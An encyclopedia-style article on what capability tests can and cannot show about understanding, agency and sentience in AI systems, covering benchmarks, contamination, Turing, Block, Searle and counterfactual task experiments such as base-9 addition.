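# Capability tests as evidence of understanding and agency in AI systems

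## From a test score to a claim about a mind

A capability test is a set of tasks that researchers score to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, such as diagnose an illness, solve an equation or keep track of what a character in a story believes. Many of these tests come from psychology and education, or imitate tests that do. When a person passes one, teachers and psychologists usually take the result as a sign that the person understands the subject, can reason abstractly or can act with a purpose. AI systems now pass many of these tests, but computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this shows, mainly because a machine can reach a right answer in ways that are rare or impossible in people.

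### How language models are trained and tested

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers build one. They break a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). A neural network predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the network's billions of numerical weights to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, human raters mark the outputs they prefer, or a program checks answers in fields such as mathematics, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Many recent models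 also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model does not go on learning while people use or test it, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out.

A benchmark is a capability test published with a standard scoring method so that others can compare systems. Benchmarks for language models have tended to become obsolete quickly. SQuAD and GLUE, two early tests of question answering and language understanding, lost most of their use when BERT, a forerunner of today's models, and its contemporaries came close to full marks. Newer models soon did the same on the harder tests that replaced them. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Keller and Eisenmann count such results as a step change in machines' ability to solve text problems with checkable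 answers, but they add that what the results reveal about the underlying cognition "remains highly disputed".

### What a score can hide

Abstract reasoning is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that a test aims to measure through behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. A score of 95% on a medical diagnosis benchmark gives her some reason to trust the model. But the model could have earned much of that score through shortcuts, patterns that yield right answers on the test items but not on the wider class of tasks those items represent. She also cannot easily rely on the model's record with similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on the disease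 she is trying to identify.

She needs transfer, which is success on tasks that differ from those the system has learned. Researchers call transfer near or far according to how much the tasks differ. Transfer is hard to establish when a test is contaminated, meaning that the model's training data contain the test's items or material close enough to raise the score. Keller and Eisenmann's example is the false-belief task, in which someone moves an object while a character is away and the child taking the test must say where the character will look for it. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, matched people on such tasks, but its training data probably included the published versions. One later study therefore had an assistant write forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Simple recall of the published wording is a poor explanation for that result,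 but GPT-4 could still have used a shortcut that works on any task of the same form.

A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic system as a model plus a harness. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The 0.83 measures the performance of the whole system, not what the model alone knows about genes.

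### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying knowledge that explains a capacity, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced, to AI. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so they may drop toys because they control their hands poorly. Testing in a way that avoids a physical limitation can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never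 the syntax.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions. This definition suits machines better than one based on knowledge, because "knowledge" is already a mental term and using it would assume part of what the tests are supposed to find out. They also insist that performance can be better or worse than competence would suggest. A student may do well by cheating, or panic and do badly despite being competent. They argue that researchers who study language models look hard for success without competence but seldom look for failure despite it.

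One of their examples comes from grammar. Experimenters can ask a model which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and have it reply with a number. Or they can check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The second method often shows more sensitivity to grammar, because the first also requires an explicit judgement about sentences. A model may therefore fail the first test because of this added requirement, not because it lacks the grammar. The same caution applies to a model that fails a hard problem when it must answer at once but solves it when it can write out its steps.

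### Understanding, agency and experience

"Understanding" has many senses. Queloz and Beckmann survey philosophers who tie it to grasping what would happen if something changed, mastering the reasons why something is so, seeing how things are connected, or bringing many cases under one rule. A working sense that overlaps with all of these is the ability to use information correctly across many situations, which is close to what Lin calls functional understanding. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and can vary from one subject to another.

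Agency, in a similar working sense, is the pursuit of goals by choosing actions in light of a model of the world. It combines goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's pursuit of some outcome explains its behaviour, with a world model that guides its actions. A thermostat has a little of the first and almost none of the second. Van Duijn and colleagues use a looser definition, on which agents act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. Many language models running in a loop inside a harness would meet that definition by construction, so a test can reveal more if it uses the stricter one.

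Neither sense entails conscious experience. A system might use information correctly in every situation tested, or steer past any number of obstacles towards a goal, without this showing whether it felt anything. Lin can therefore consistently credit current models with substantial functional understanding in some areas and deny that they are conscious.

### Two steps

An argument from a test score to a claim about a mind has two steps. The first goes from the score to a general capacity, for instance from high marks on analogy puzzles to an ability to reason by analogy. The second goes from that capacity to a mental or agentic property, such as understanding. Experiments can settle much of the first step, since it concerns how widely the success extends. The second also depends on what one thinks the property requires, so two people who agree about every experiment may still disagree about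 it.

With people, both steps are usually safe, and hardly anyone notices taking them. Someone who can explain how a pump works can generally also predict what it will do and find out why it has stopped. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is risky with language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. A model may explain something well using one set of mechanisms and then predict badly using another.

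The characteristic mistake in the second step is to treat human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms, which *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) discusses as the "ascription fallacy". The paper's target is Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million decisions by participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers offered it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. For one of the central experiments, Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task but no training on the human data, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Many different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a good fit is only weak evidence for any one of them.

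### One item, five explanations

In one of the letter puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what ijk changes to. According to *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001), most people describe the change as replacing the rightmost letter with its successor in the alphabet, and answer ijl. Other rules also fit the change. Replacing the rightmost letter with d gives ijd, and replacing every c with d leaves ijk unchanged. Mitchell admits that she may be unable to convince someone who prefers ijd. Her case for ijl rests on a sense of the appropriate level of abstraction that nearly everyone shares. A scorer who marks only ijl as correct is therefore partly measuring agreement with people.

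A language model that answers ijl may have remembered the answer. A lecture slide on the University of Sussex's website, *At least three good answers*, gives this puzzle with the answer ijl and its rule, and a page at Indiana University lists the same puzzle. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, note that researchers who tested the language model GPT-3 on puzzles of this type conceded that a number of web pages discuss them. These pages make recall plausible, but they don't prove that a particular model recalled the answer.

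A model could also reach the answer by a shortcut. The alphabet is a very familiar sequence, so the model could copy "ij" and add the letter after k without using the change from abc to abd.

A narrow procedure does use the example. It works out how far the last letter moved and moves the last letter of the new string by the same amount, so it handles many strings that are new to the model. It goes wrong when the structure changes. Mitchell's follow-up question is what iijjkk becomes. The procedure gives iijjkl, whereas most people see three pairs and answer iijjll. For kji the procedure gives kjj, but most people notice that the string runs backwards and prefer lji.

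A general procedure can also handle these variations without resembling human thought. A program might generate thousands of candidate rules, discard those that do not fit the example and keep the one that describes both strings most simply. Similarly, Millière and Rathkopf count a general algorithm for addition as competence even if no person adds that way. They do not count a giant table of memorised sums, because it is no help with a new sum.

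Or the procedure might be both general and like a person's. Hofstadter and Mitchell's program Copycat, written to model human analogy-making, is an attempt at this. In Mitchell's account, the doubled letters in iijjkk lead the program to replace the concept "letter" with "group of letters", and the rule changes accordingly. But the program is only partly like a person. *The Copycat Project* explains that people tend to read strings from left to right and know the alphabet better forwards than backwards, and that both biases were deliberately left out.

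Two variations of the item separate some of these explanations:

| Explanation of ijl | If abc changes to abe, ijk changes to | If abc changes to abd, iijjkk changes to |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | ijl, or a guess | a guess, unless the model remembers this item too |
| Shortcut | ijl | iijjkl |
| Narrow procedure | ijm | iijjkl |
| General procedure unlike a person's | ijm | iijjll |
| General procedure like a person's | ijm | iijjll |

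If a model gets its score from a remembered answer, a shortcut or a narrow procedure, the score doesn't show a general capacity. Either general procedure would show one, at least for letter strings, but a claim about abstract reasoning at large would need transfer to much less similar tasks. The difference between the two general procedures matters at the second step. Millière and Rathkopf would credit a model using either one with real competence, while Da Pelo and colleagues require some likeness of structure as well as function before they call a system cognitively plausible. The first view seems right for understanding in the working sense, which concerns how widely a system can use information, not how it does so. The claim that a model thinks as people do depends entirely on whether its mechanism resembles theirs.

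The explanations can also be true together. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on a form of arithmetic. The networks developed a general algorithm while memorised answers were still interfering with it, and their scores on new problems stayed low until training removed the memorised answers. A language model might likewise recall ijl and also have a procedure that could have produced it.

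Different rows of the table call for different kinds of evidence. A search of the training data can show whether recall was possible, and unsolved problems have no published solution to recall. Altered items expose shortcuts and narrow procedures, but only while they are new. Mitchell published iijjkk in 2001, so a model may have seen that one too. Asking a system to state its rule can reveal that it gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Unfamiliar games test whether it can discover goals and act on them, and comparisons across many benchmarks show how strongly success in one area correlates with success in another.

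Both general procedures give the same right answers to the two variations, so a right answer cannot show which one a model used. The procedures might still differ in their mistakes and internal workings. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish finding that a model encodes information from finding that it uses that information, which requires an intervention. In the letter puzzle, researchers might look inside the model for a representation of kk as a group and suppress it. If the answer then changed from iijjll to iijjkl, they would have evidence that the model had been relying on the group, as people seem to.

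## Philosophical arguments about what behaviour can show

### Turing's imitation game

Philosophers argued about whether behaviour can show that a machine thinks long before any machine could hold a conversation. The mathematician Alan Turing framed that argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players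 correctly after five minutes.

Turing treated success in the game as sufficient but not necessary. He accepted that a machine might lose because it thought very differently from a person, so a loss would not show that it couldn't think. The game also rewards resemblance to people, not just ability. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later remarks that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because perfect accuracy would give it away. Most modern capability tests mark answers right or wrong, so they don't reward resemblance to people, but they lack the free questioning that made the game demanding.

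Turing defended that questioning in reply to Professor Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can observe another person's feelings either, and that people get by with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also pointed out that examiners already use oral questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his imagined example, an examiner asks a poet why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The poet replies that "a spring day" would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the poet says nobody wants that comparison. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet replies that the phrase means a typical one. To keep answering, the poet must combine facts about metre, weather and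 compliments in ways that no one could easily prepare. The polite convention is weaker support, because it seems reasonable among people, who have similar brains and learn language in similar ways, but a machine has neither similarity to them.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of good conversation could guarantee intelligence. He first revised Turing's criterion, which relies on human judges. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges may also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore removed the judge and considered defining conversational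 intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He chose "capacity" because a person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid keeps the capacity without showing it.

He then described a machine that has this capacity and nothing else. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always makes sense. To keep that side consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The replies are always sensible, but Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because any wit in the conversation comes from the programmers.

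Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, a view he calls psychologism. This view rules out only certain processes, such as searching a list, and does not require the processes to be human. Block would still call Martians intelligent if they traded with us, wrote for our journals and turned out to process information quite differently.

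The reply *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, explains its lack of intelligence. This would require some difference in behaviour that Block's description does not rule out. One possible difference is that the machine has no lines left when the hour ends. Block answers that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. He also considers a proposal that a system should count as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. That would probably exclude his machine, but it makes intelligence depend on internal processing, which is his main point.

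### How large the table would be

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates the size of Block's table for conversations of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Each position can hold any of 10⁴ words, so there are (10⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Most of those strings of words are nonsense, so a table of sensible conversations would be smaller. Block allows for this by guessing that 10¹⁵ of the roughly 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences make sense. He puts about a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. On his guess, even a table of 100-word conversations, each five such sentences long, would need 10⁷⁵ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

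Block accepts that a machine storing every possible conversation may be physically impossible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. So passing a conversational test does not entail intelligence, but no one could build a system that passes an open-ended test by storing every conversation. The second point matters more for learning about an actual machine. If it replies sensibly to whatever people choose to ask, it must be producing many replies that nobody stored. Choi similarly argues that a finite rulebook cannot list the answers to every possible sum, so a rulebook that handles them all must contain a procedure for adding.

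The argument from size, however, rules out a table of answers only when the questions are too varied for anyone to list in advance. A benchmark with a few thousand fixed questions doesn't meet this condition, and a table of its answers would fit on a phone. Block also suggests that a machine with a modest store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble.

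### Searle's Chinese room

Block's argument excludes some programs, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, aimed to show that no program could produce understanding just by running. His immediate target was a set of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Although the story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, a program supplied with general information about restaurants can answer that he didn't, as a person would.

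Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with a large collection of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. People outside hand in stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the stories. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

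The best-known response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper he works on, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. A defender can say that the memorised rules form a second system within him, which understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle replies that the only reason to believe in this second system is that it passes the Turing test, and the value of that test is what is in dispute.

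This is a fair objection to anyone who infers understanding from a passed test alone. But Searle also assumes that he would know if part of him understood Chinese, which his opponents deny. Choi tries to avoid the question of who in the room understands by looking at the rulebook. Choi argues that wherever there is a standard for correct answers, meaning consists of choosing and ordering the right operations, so the rules can supply it. That will not persuade someone who thinks that understanding "hamburger" includes knowing that it refers to hamburgers. Block takes the middle position that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent and others are not, depending on how the causal relations among their states compare with those among ours.

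If understanding is taken in the working sense, as the ability to use information correctly across many situations, the room would understand its stories if its answers held up under varied questioning. Searle would call that a metaphor, like saying that an automatic door understands instructions from its photoelectric cell. His argument concerns only whether such a capacity amounts to understanding in his literal sense, so it gives no reason to doubt that a high score reflects a general capacity. If the argument succeeds, however, no score by a program could help to show that the program understands in that literal sense.

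### Whether language models are tables

Some critics have described language models in terms that bring Block's machine to mind. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who wrote that a model would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of inputs and responses to reply coherently to unfamiliar remarks. Yetman argues instead that models sometimes work with representations, internal states that stand in for features of something else. He proposes four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent a feature:

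- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can make use of that information.
- Using it enables behaviour towards the feature that survives small changes in circumstances.
- The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to find their way, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk. Yetman defines the first condition mathematically. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) is the average surprise in learning R's value and H(R|z) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows z. The difference is zero if R and z are unrelated.

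A lookup table cannot answer a question it has no entry for, so Yetman looks at tests of models outside their training data. Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. They then trained it again, leaving out a quarter of the tree of possible games, and tested it on games from the whole tree. This time 99.98% of its moves were legal, though many of the positions had not appeared in its training data.

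Patel and Pavlick showed a pre-trained language model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. They also shifted the codes systematically, so that every pair was new but the colours kept their relative positions, and the model scored 36%. Remembering published colour codes could not have helped it there, so it seems to have used the structure of the colour space.

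A critic could say that models are looser lookup tables, which group similar inputs together. Such a table might translate "kitty" as *chaton* because the word shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups are themselves representations of features of the input. This preserves his conclusion but shows that it is modest, since a device that compares letter pairs understands very little about cats. Yetman takes no position on whether models understand anything, and he accepts that tests of this kind suggest representations without proving them. His cases make it implausible that models always look answers up, though models may still use shortcuts and narrow procedures.

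### What belief and desire require

Theories of belief and desire disagree about what must underlie behaviour, so the same test result can be strong evidence on one theory and weak evidence on another. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies the main theories to language agents, which are models with a harness that stores observations and plans. Its chief example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing record of memories. The language model rates the importance of the memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan.

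Suppose that a test gives an agent a high score for organising a party like this. The theories would treat the result as follows:

| Theory | What it takes to have a belief or desire | What the party shows |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being inclined to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | Strong evidence, if the agent would also adjust its actions when circumstances changed |
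| Interpretationism | Behaving in a way that makes sense as the rational pursuit of those desires | Strong evidence, because the goal unifies many otherwise unrelated conversations |
| Wide dispositionalism | Having such inclinations and also being inclined to have certain conscious experiences | Partial evidence; without experience the agent is at best a borderline believer |
| Representationalism | Having internal states with content that cause the right behaviour | Evidence that needs support from facts about the agent's internal states |
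| Psychofunctionalism | Having states with the roles that scientific psychology finds in people | Little, unless the agent's organisation is like a person's |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents easily meet the representationalist standard, because the agents' memories are English sentences about what they have observed and want, and these sentences affect what they do. Searle could object that the sentences have meaning only for the people who read them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that most theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires, with wide dispositionalism and psychofunctionalism as the main exceptions. They are less sure about a language model on its own, which may not have stable enough desires to count as an agent, so the party is evidence about the model and its harness together.

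Interpretationism has trouble with Block's machine because the machine's conversation makes perfect sense as Aunt Bertha's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a condition that would exclude it, based on the example of a marionette. However lifelike its movements, a marionette has no beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. Similarly, a programmer thought of each reply that Block's machine gives. The condition does not obviously exclude the Smallville agent, because the researchers wrote its goal of a party but did not think up the conversations that led to it. But Block says that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, and the condition does not exclude that machine. An interpretationist must either add a requirement about internal processing or accept that the accidental machine has beliefs.

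### The gaming problem

Questions about feeling raise a further difficulty, because people have written so much about their own feelings. In an essay carried by YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain that comparative psychologists have no single decisive test for sentience, the capacity to feel, in other animals. The psychologists look instead for many behavioural and physiological signs, called markers. For instance, nursing an injury is some evidence that an animal feels pain. Birch thinks inferences like this are reasonable for animals that have nervous systems like ours and evolved as we did.

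In an interview, Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), he describes what he calls the gaming problem for AI systems. A language model learns from trillions of words of human text, and its training rewards it for imitating human behaviour. That text includes many descriptions of pain, so a model, unlike a crab, could draw on them to describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. Gaming need not involve any intention to deceive, since training on human text is enough to produce the markers. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* compares the situation to greenwashing, in which a company learns what consumers accept as evidence of concern for the environment and fakes it.

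Imitation is a less serious problem for tests of many intellectual capacities. A model can talk about grief as people do without grieving, but it cannot correctly answer thousands of new multiplication problems without some way of finding the products. Some signs of understanding fall between these cases. A model may produce a confident tone, a fluent explanation or a remark such as "now I see" simply because people who understand things often write that way. Tests that check what a system can do with its explanation are less vulnerable to such imitation than tests that reward the explanation itself.

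Even for sentience, some evidence remains useful despite the gaming problem. Built In recommends looking for deep computational markers, which are features of how a system works that it could not produce by copying surface behaviour. A model would be a serious candidate for sentience if it had developed features that scientists associate with consciousness in humans without anyone deliberately building them in. Researchers lack sufficient access to models' workings, but this may be a technical problem they can solve. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later paper by Birch, agrees that tests should include the system's architecture but suggests that the gaming problem might be solved in a way that keeps behaviour useful as evidence. For example, developers could train a model on text with all discussion of feelings removed. If it then described something like pain, imitation would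 be a much poorer explanation.

### Mistakes in the other direction

The arguments so far mostly warn against being too impressed by success. Millière and Rathkopf describe two errors that lead people to underrate machines. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is concluding that a system lacks a capacity when something incidental caused it to fail. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

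A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it does. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat an internal calculation many times before it answers. Researchers asked it to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something, the missing word, was too big. After a few repetitions its answer was "jars", but after more it was "glow sticks", which is correct. Its weights were the same both times, so the first answer does not show that it lacked the ability to solve the problem.

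Someone could abuse this idea to excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf's account of auxiliary demands suggests a safeguard. The demand must be separate from the capacity the test is meant to measure, and it must lower performance. For example, anyone who blames a failure on unclear instructions should be able to show that clearer instructions raise the score.

The second error Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a system has a real competence because it works differently from people. One defence of the human standard is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but not a list of requirements. Block would agree, since he counts his Martians as intelligent. Millière and Rathkopf's view also doesn't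 credit his lookup table with competence, because they require a competence to extend to new cases. Their view does conflict with psychofunctionalism if that theory is extended from beliefs to competences such as addition. But a person could accept their view of competence and still hold that beliefs need a humanlike organisation.

### The dispute in numbers

Much of this disagreement concerns two probabilities: how often systems with a capacity pass a test, and how often systems without it pass. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior, the probability that one gave the capacity before seeing the result. The probability of the capacity after a pass is

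(prior × pass rate with the capacity) ÷ (prior × pass rate with it + (1 − prior) × pass rate without it).

The numbers here are made up for illustration. The prior probability that a system has the capacity is 0.3, and a system that has it passes with probability 0.9. If systems without the capacity pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79. If they pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56), or 0.33. The third row of the table adds an incidental obstacle that makes half of the capable systems fail.

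| Illustrative test | Pass rate with the capacity | Pass rate without it | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to pass without the capacity | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Easy to pass without the capacity | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Has an incidental obstacle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Block's machine shows that a system without the capacity could conceivably pass any test of conversation. But the lookup table it needs is so large that this method adds practically nothing to the pass rate of real systems in open-ended conversation. Contamination, shortcuts and gaming can raise that rate. Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of treating a failure from the third row as if it belonged to the first, and so concluding 0.05 instead of the correct 0.19. Someone who accepts Searle's argument gives a prior of zero to the claim that running a program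 is enough for literal understanding, and no test result can raise a prior of zero.

Running more tests helps only modestly when each is easy to pass without the capacity. Ten independent passes on tests like the one in the second row would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.58, a smaller increase than a single pass on the test in the first row would give. If the same shortcut works on all ten tests, the later passes add little or nothing.

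### Why consciousness is harder

For many capacities, researchers can estimate how often systems with and without the capacity would pass a test. In arithmetic, for example, they can build a system known to rely on memorised sums and measure how often it solves new ones. They can also check whether a system that uses a general method passes as often as it should. A test of consciousness in machines would need similar checks, which tests of understanding were not designed to provide. Since understanding in the working sense does not entail experience, a high score on a test of understanding could be about equally likely with or without consciousness.

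Capability and consciousness may still be connected. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that many features that theories associate with consciousness overlap with those that general intelligence seems to need. On such theories, a very capable system is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple one. But behaviour is the most superficial of the five levels at which they look for evidence. The others are the system's computations, its causal structure, its organisation as a living body and its relation to its environment. Their model gives more weight to evidence about fine-grained organisation than to surface evidence.

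When they applied the model to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and which level they assumed to matter most. They warn against treating this range as an established estimate. Better tests of understanding would do little to narrow it, because researchers have not confirmed consciousness in any AI system and so cannot check how often a conscious machine would pass such a test, or how much less often an unconscious one would.

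## Experiments with altered versions of familiar tests

### Changing a rule and keeping the reasoning

A model that adds numbers correctly may have a general procedure for addition, or one that works only under the conditions most common in its training data. Researchers try to tell these apart with a counterfactual variant, a version of a familiar task that changes a usual assumption while the reasoning stays the same. They then compare the system's scores on the two versions. A general procedure should do about equally well on both, while a procedure tied to the usual assumption should do worse on the variant. (Causal counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, are another kind of test.)

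In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested addition this way. People normally write numbers in base 10, where a column carries over when it reaches ten, but in base 9 it carries over at nine. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, with no carrying. In base 9, the units add up to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the same thing happens and the answer is 100. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who only remembers that 27 + 62 makes 89 will get the second one wrong.

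A model could also fail the variant because it missed the instruction about the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question about the same rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number follows a given one (8 is followed by 10). GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it had mostly grasped the rule, but it could not apply it reliably. When told to think step by step, it got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9.

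### Eleven tasks

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on all eleven tasks, including addition. The researchers told it to think step by step in every task except writing programs. A range means that they tried several changes.

| Task | Usual assumption | Changed assumption | Usual accuracy (%) | Changed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
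| Working out what a Python program returns | Lists are numbered from 0 | Lists are numbered from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Writing a Python program | Lists are numbered from 0 | Lists are numbered from 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English word order | Five other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | Premises violate common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
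| Giving the coordinates of objects | Usual compass directions | Directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Writing code that draws an object | Upright | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
| Placing fingers for guitar chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Naming a particular note in a melody | Usual key | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 |
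| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Usual rules | One rule reversed | 100.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4's drop in chess is worse than it looks, because half of the openings were legal and guessing would score 50%. The drop occurred even though GPT-4 correctly answered every question about the new starting position of the knights and bishops.

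Other results suggest that unfamiliarity caused much of the loss. GPT-4 scored higher in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%) than in base 9, although both are further from base 10 and base 16 needs six extra digits. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so they appear more often in text. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 scored best with drop D, which is popular in heavier styles of music. In the logic task, all four models that Wu and colleagues tested did better when more of the premises were true, though the truth of the premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

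But the models did better than chance on most variants, and those that were stronger on the usual tasks were generally stronger on the altered ones too, so they were not simply reciting. With sixteen worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so it must already have had most of what the task required. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite.

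Wu and colleagues also tested longer sums. Going from two digits to four lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memory, since a remembered answer should not get harder to produce as the sum gets longer. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between bases, because an unreliable general procedure would also lose accuracy quickly with longer numbers, as each extra column adds another chance of error.

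### The letter-string dispute

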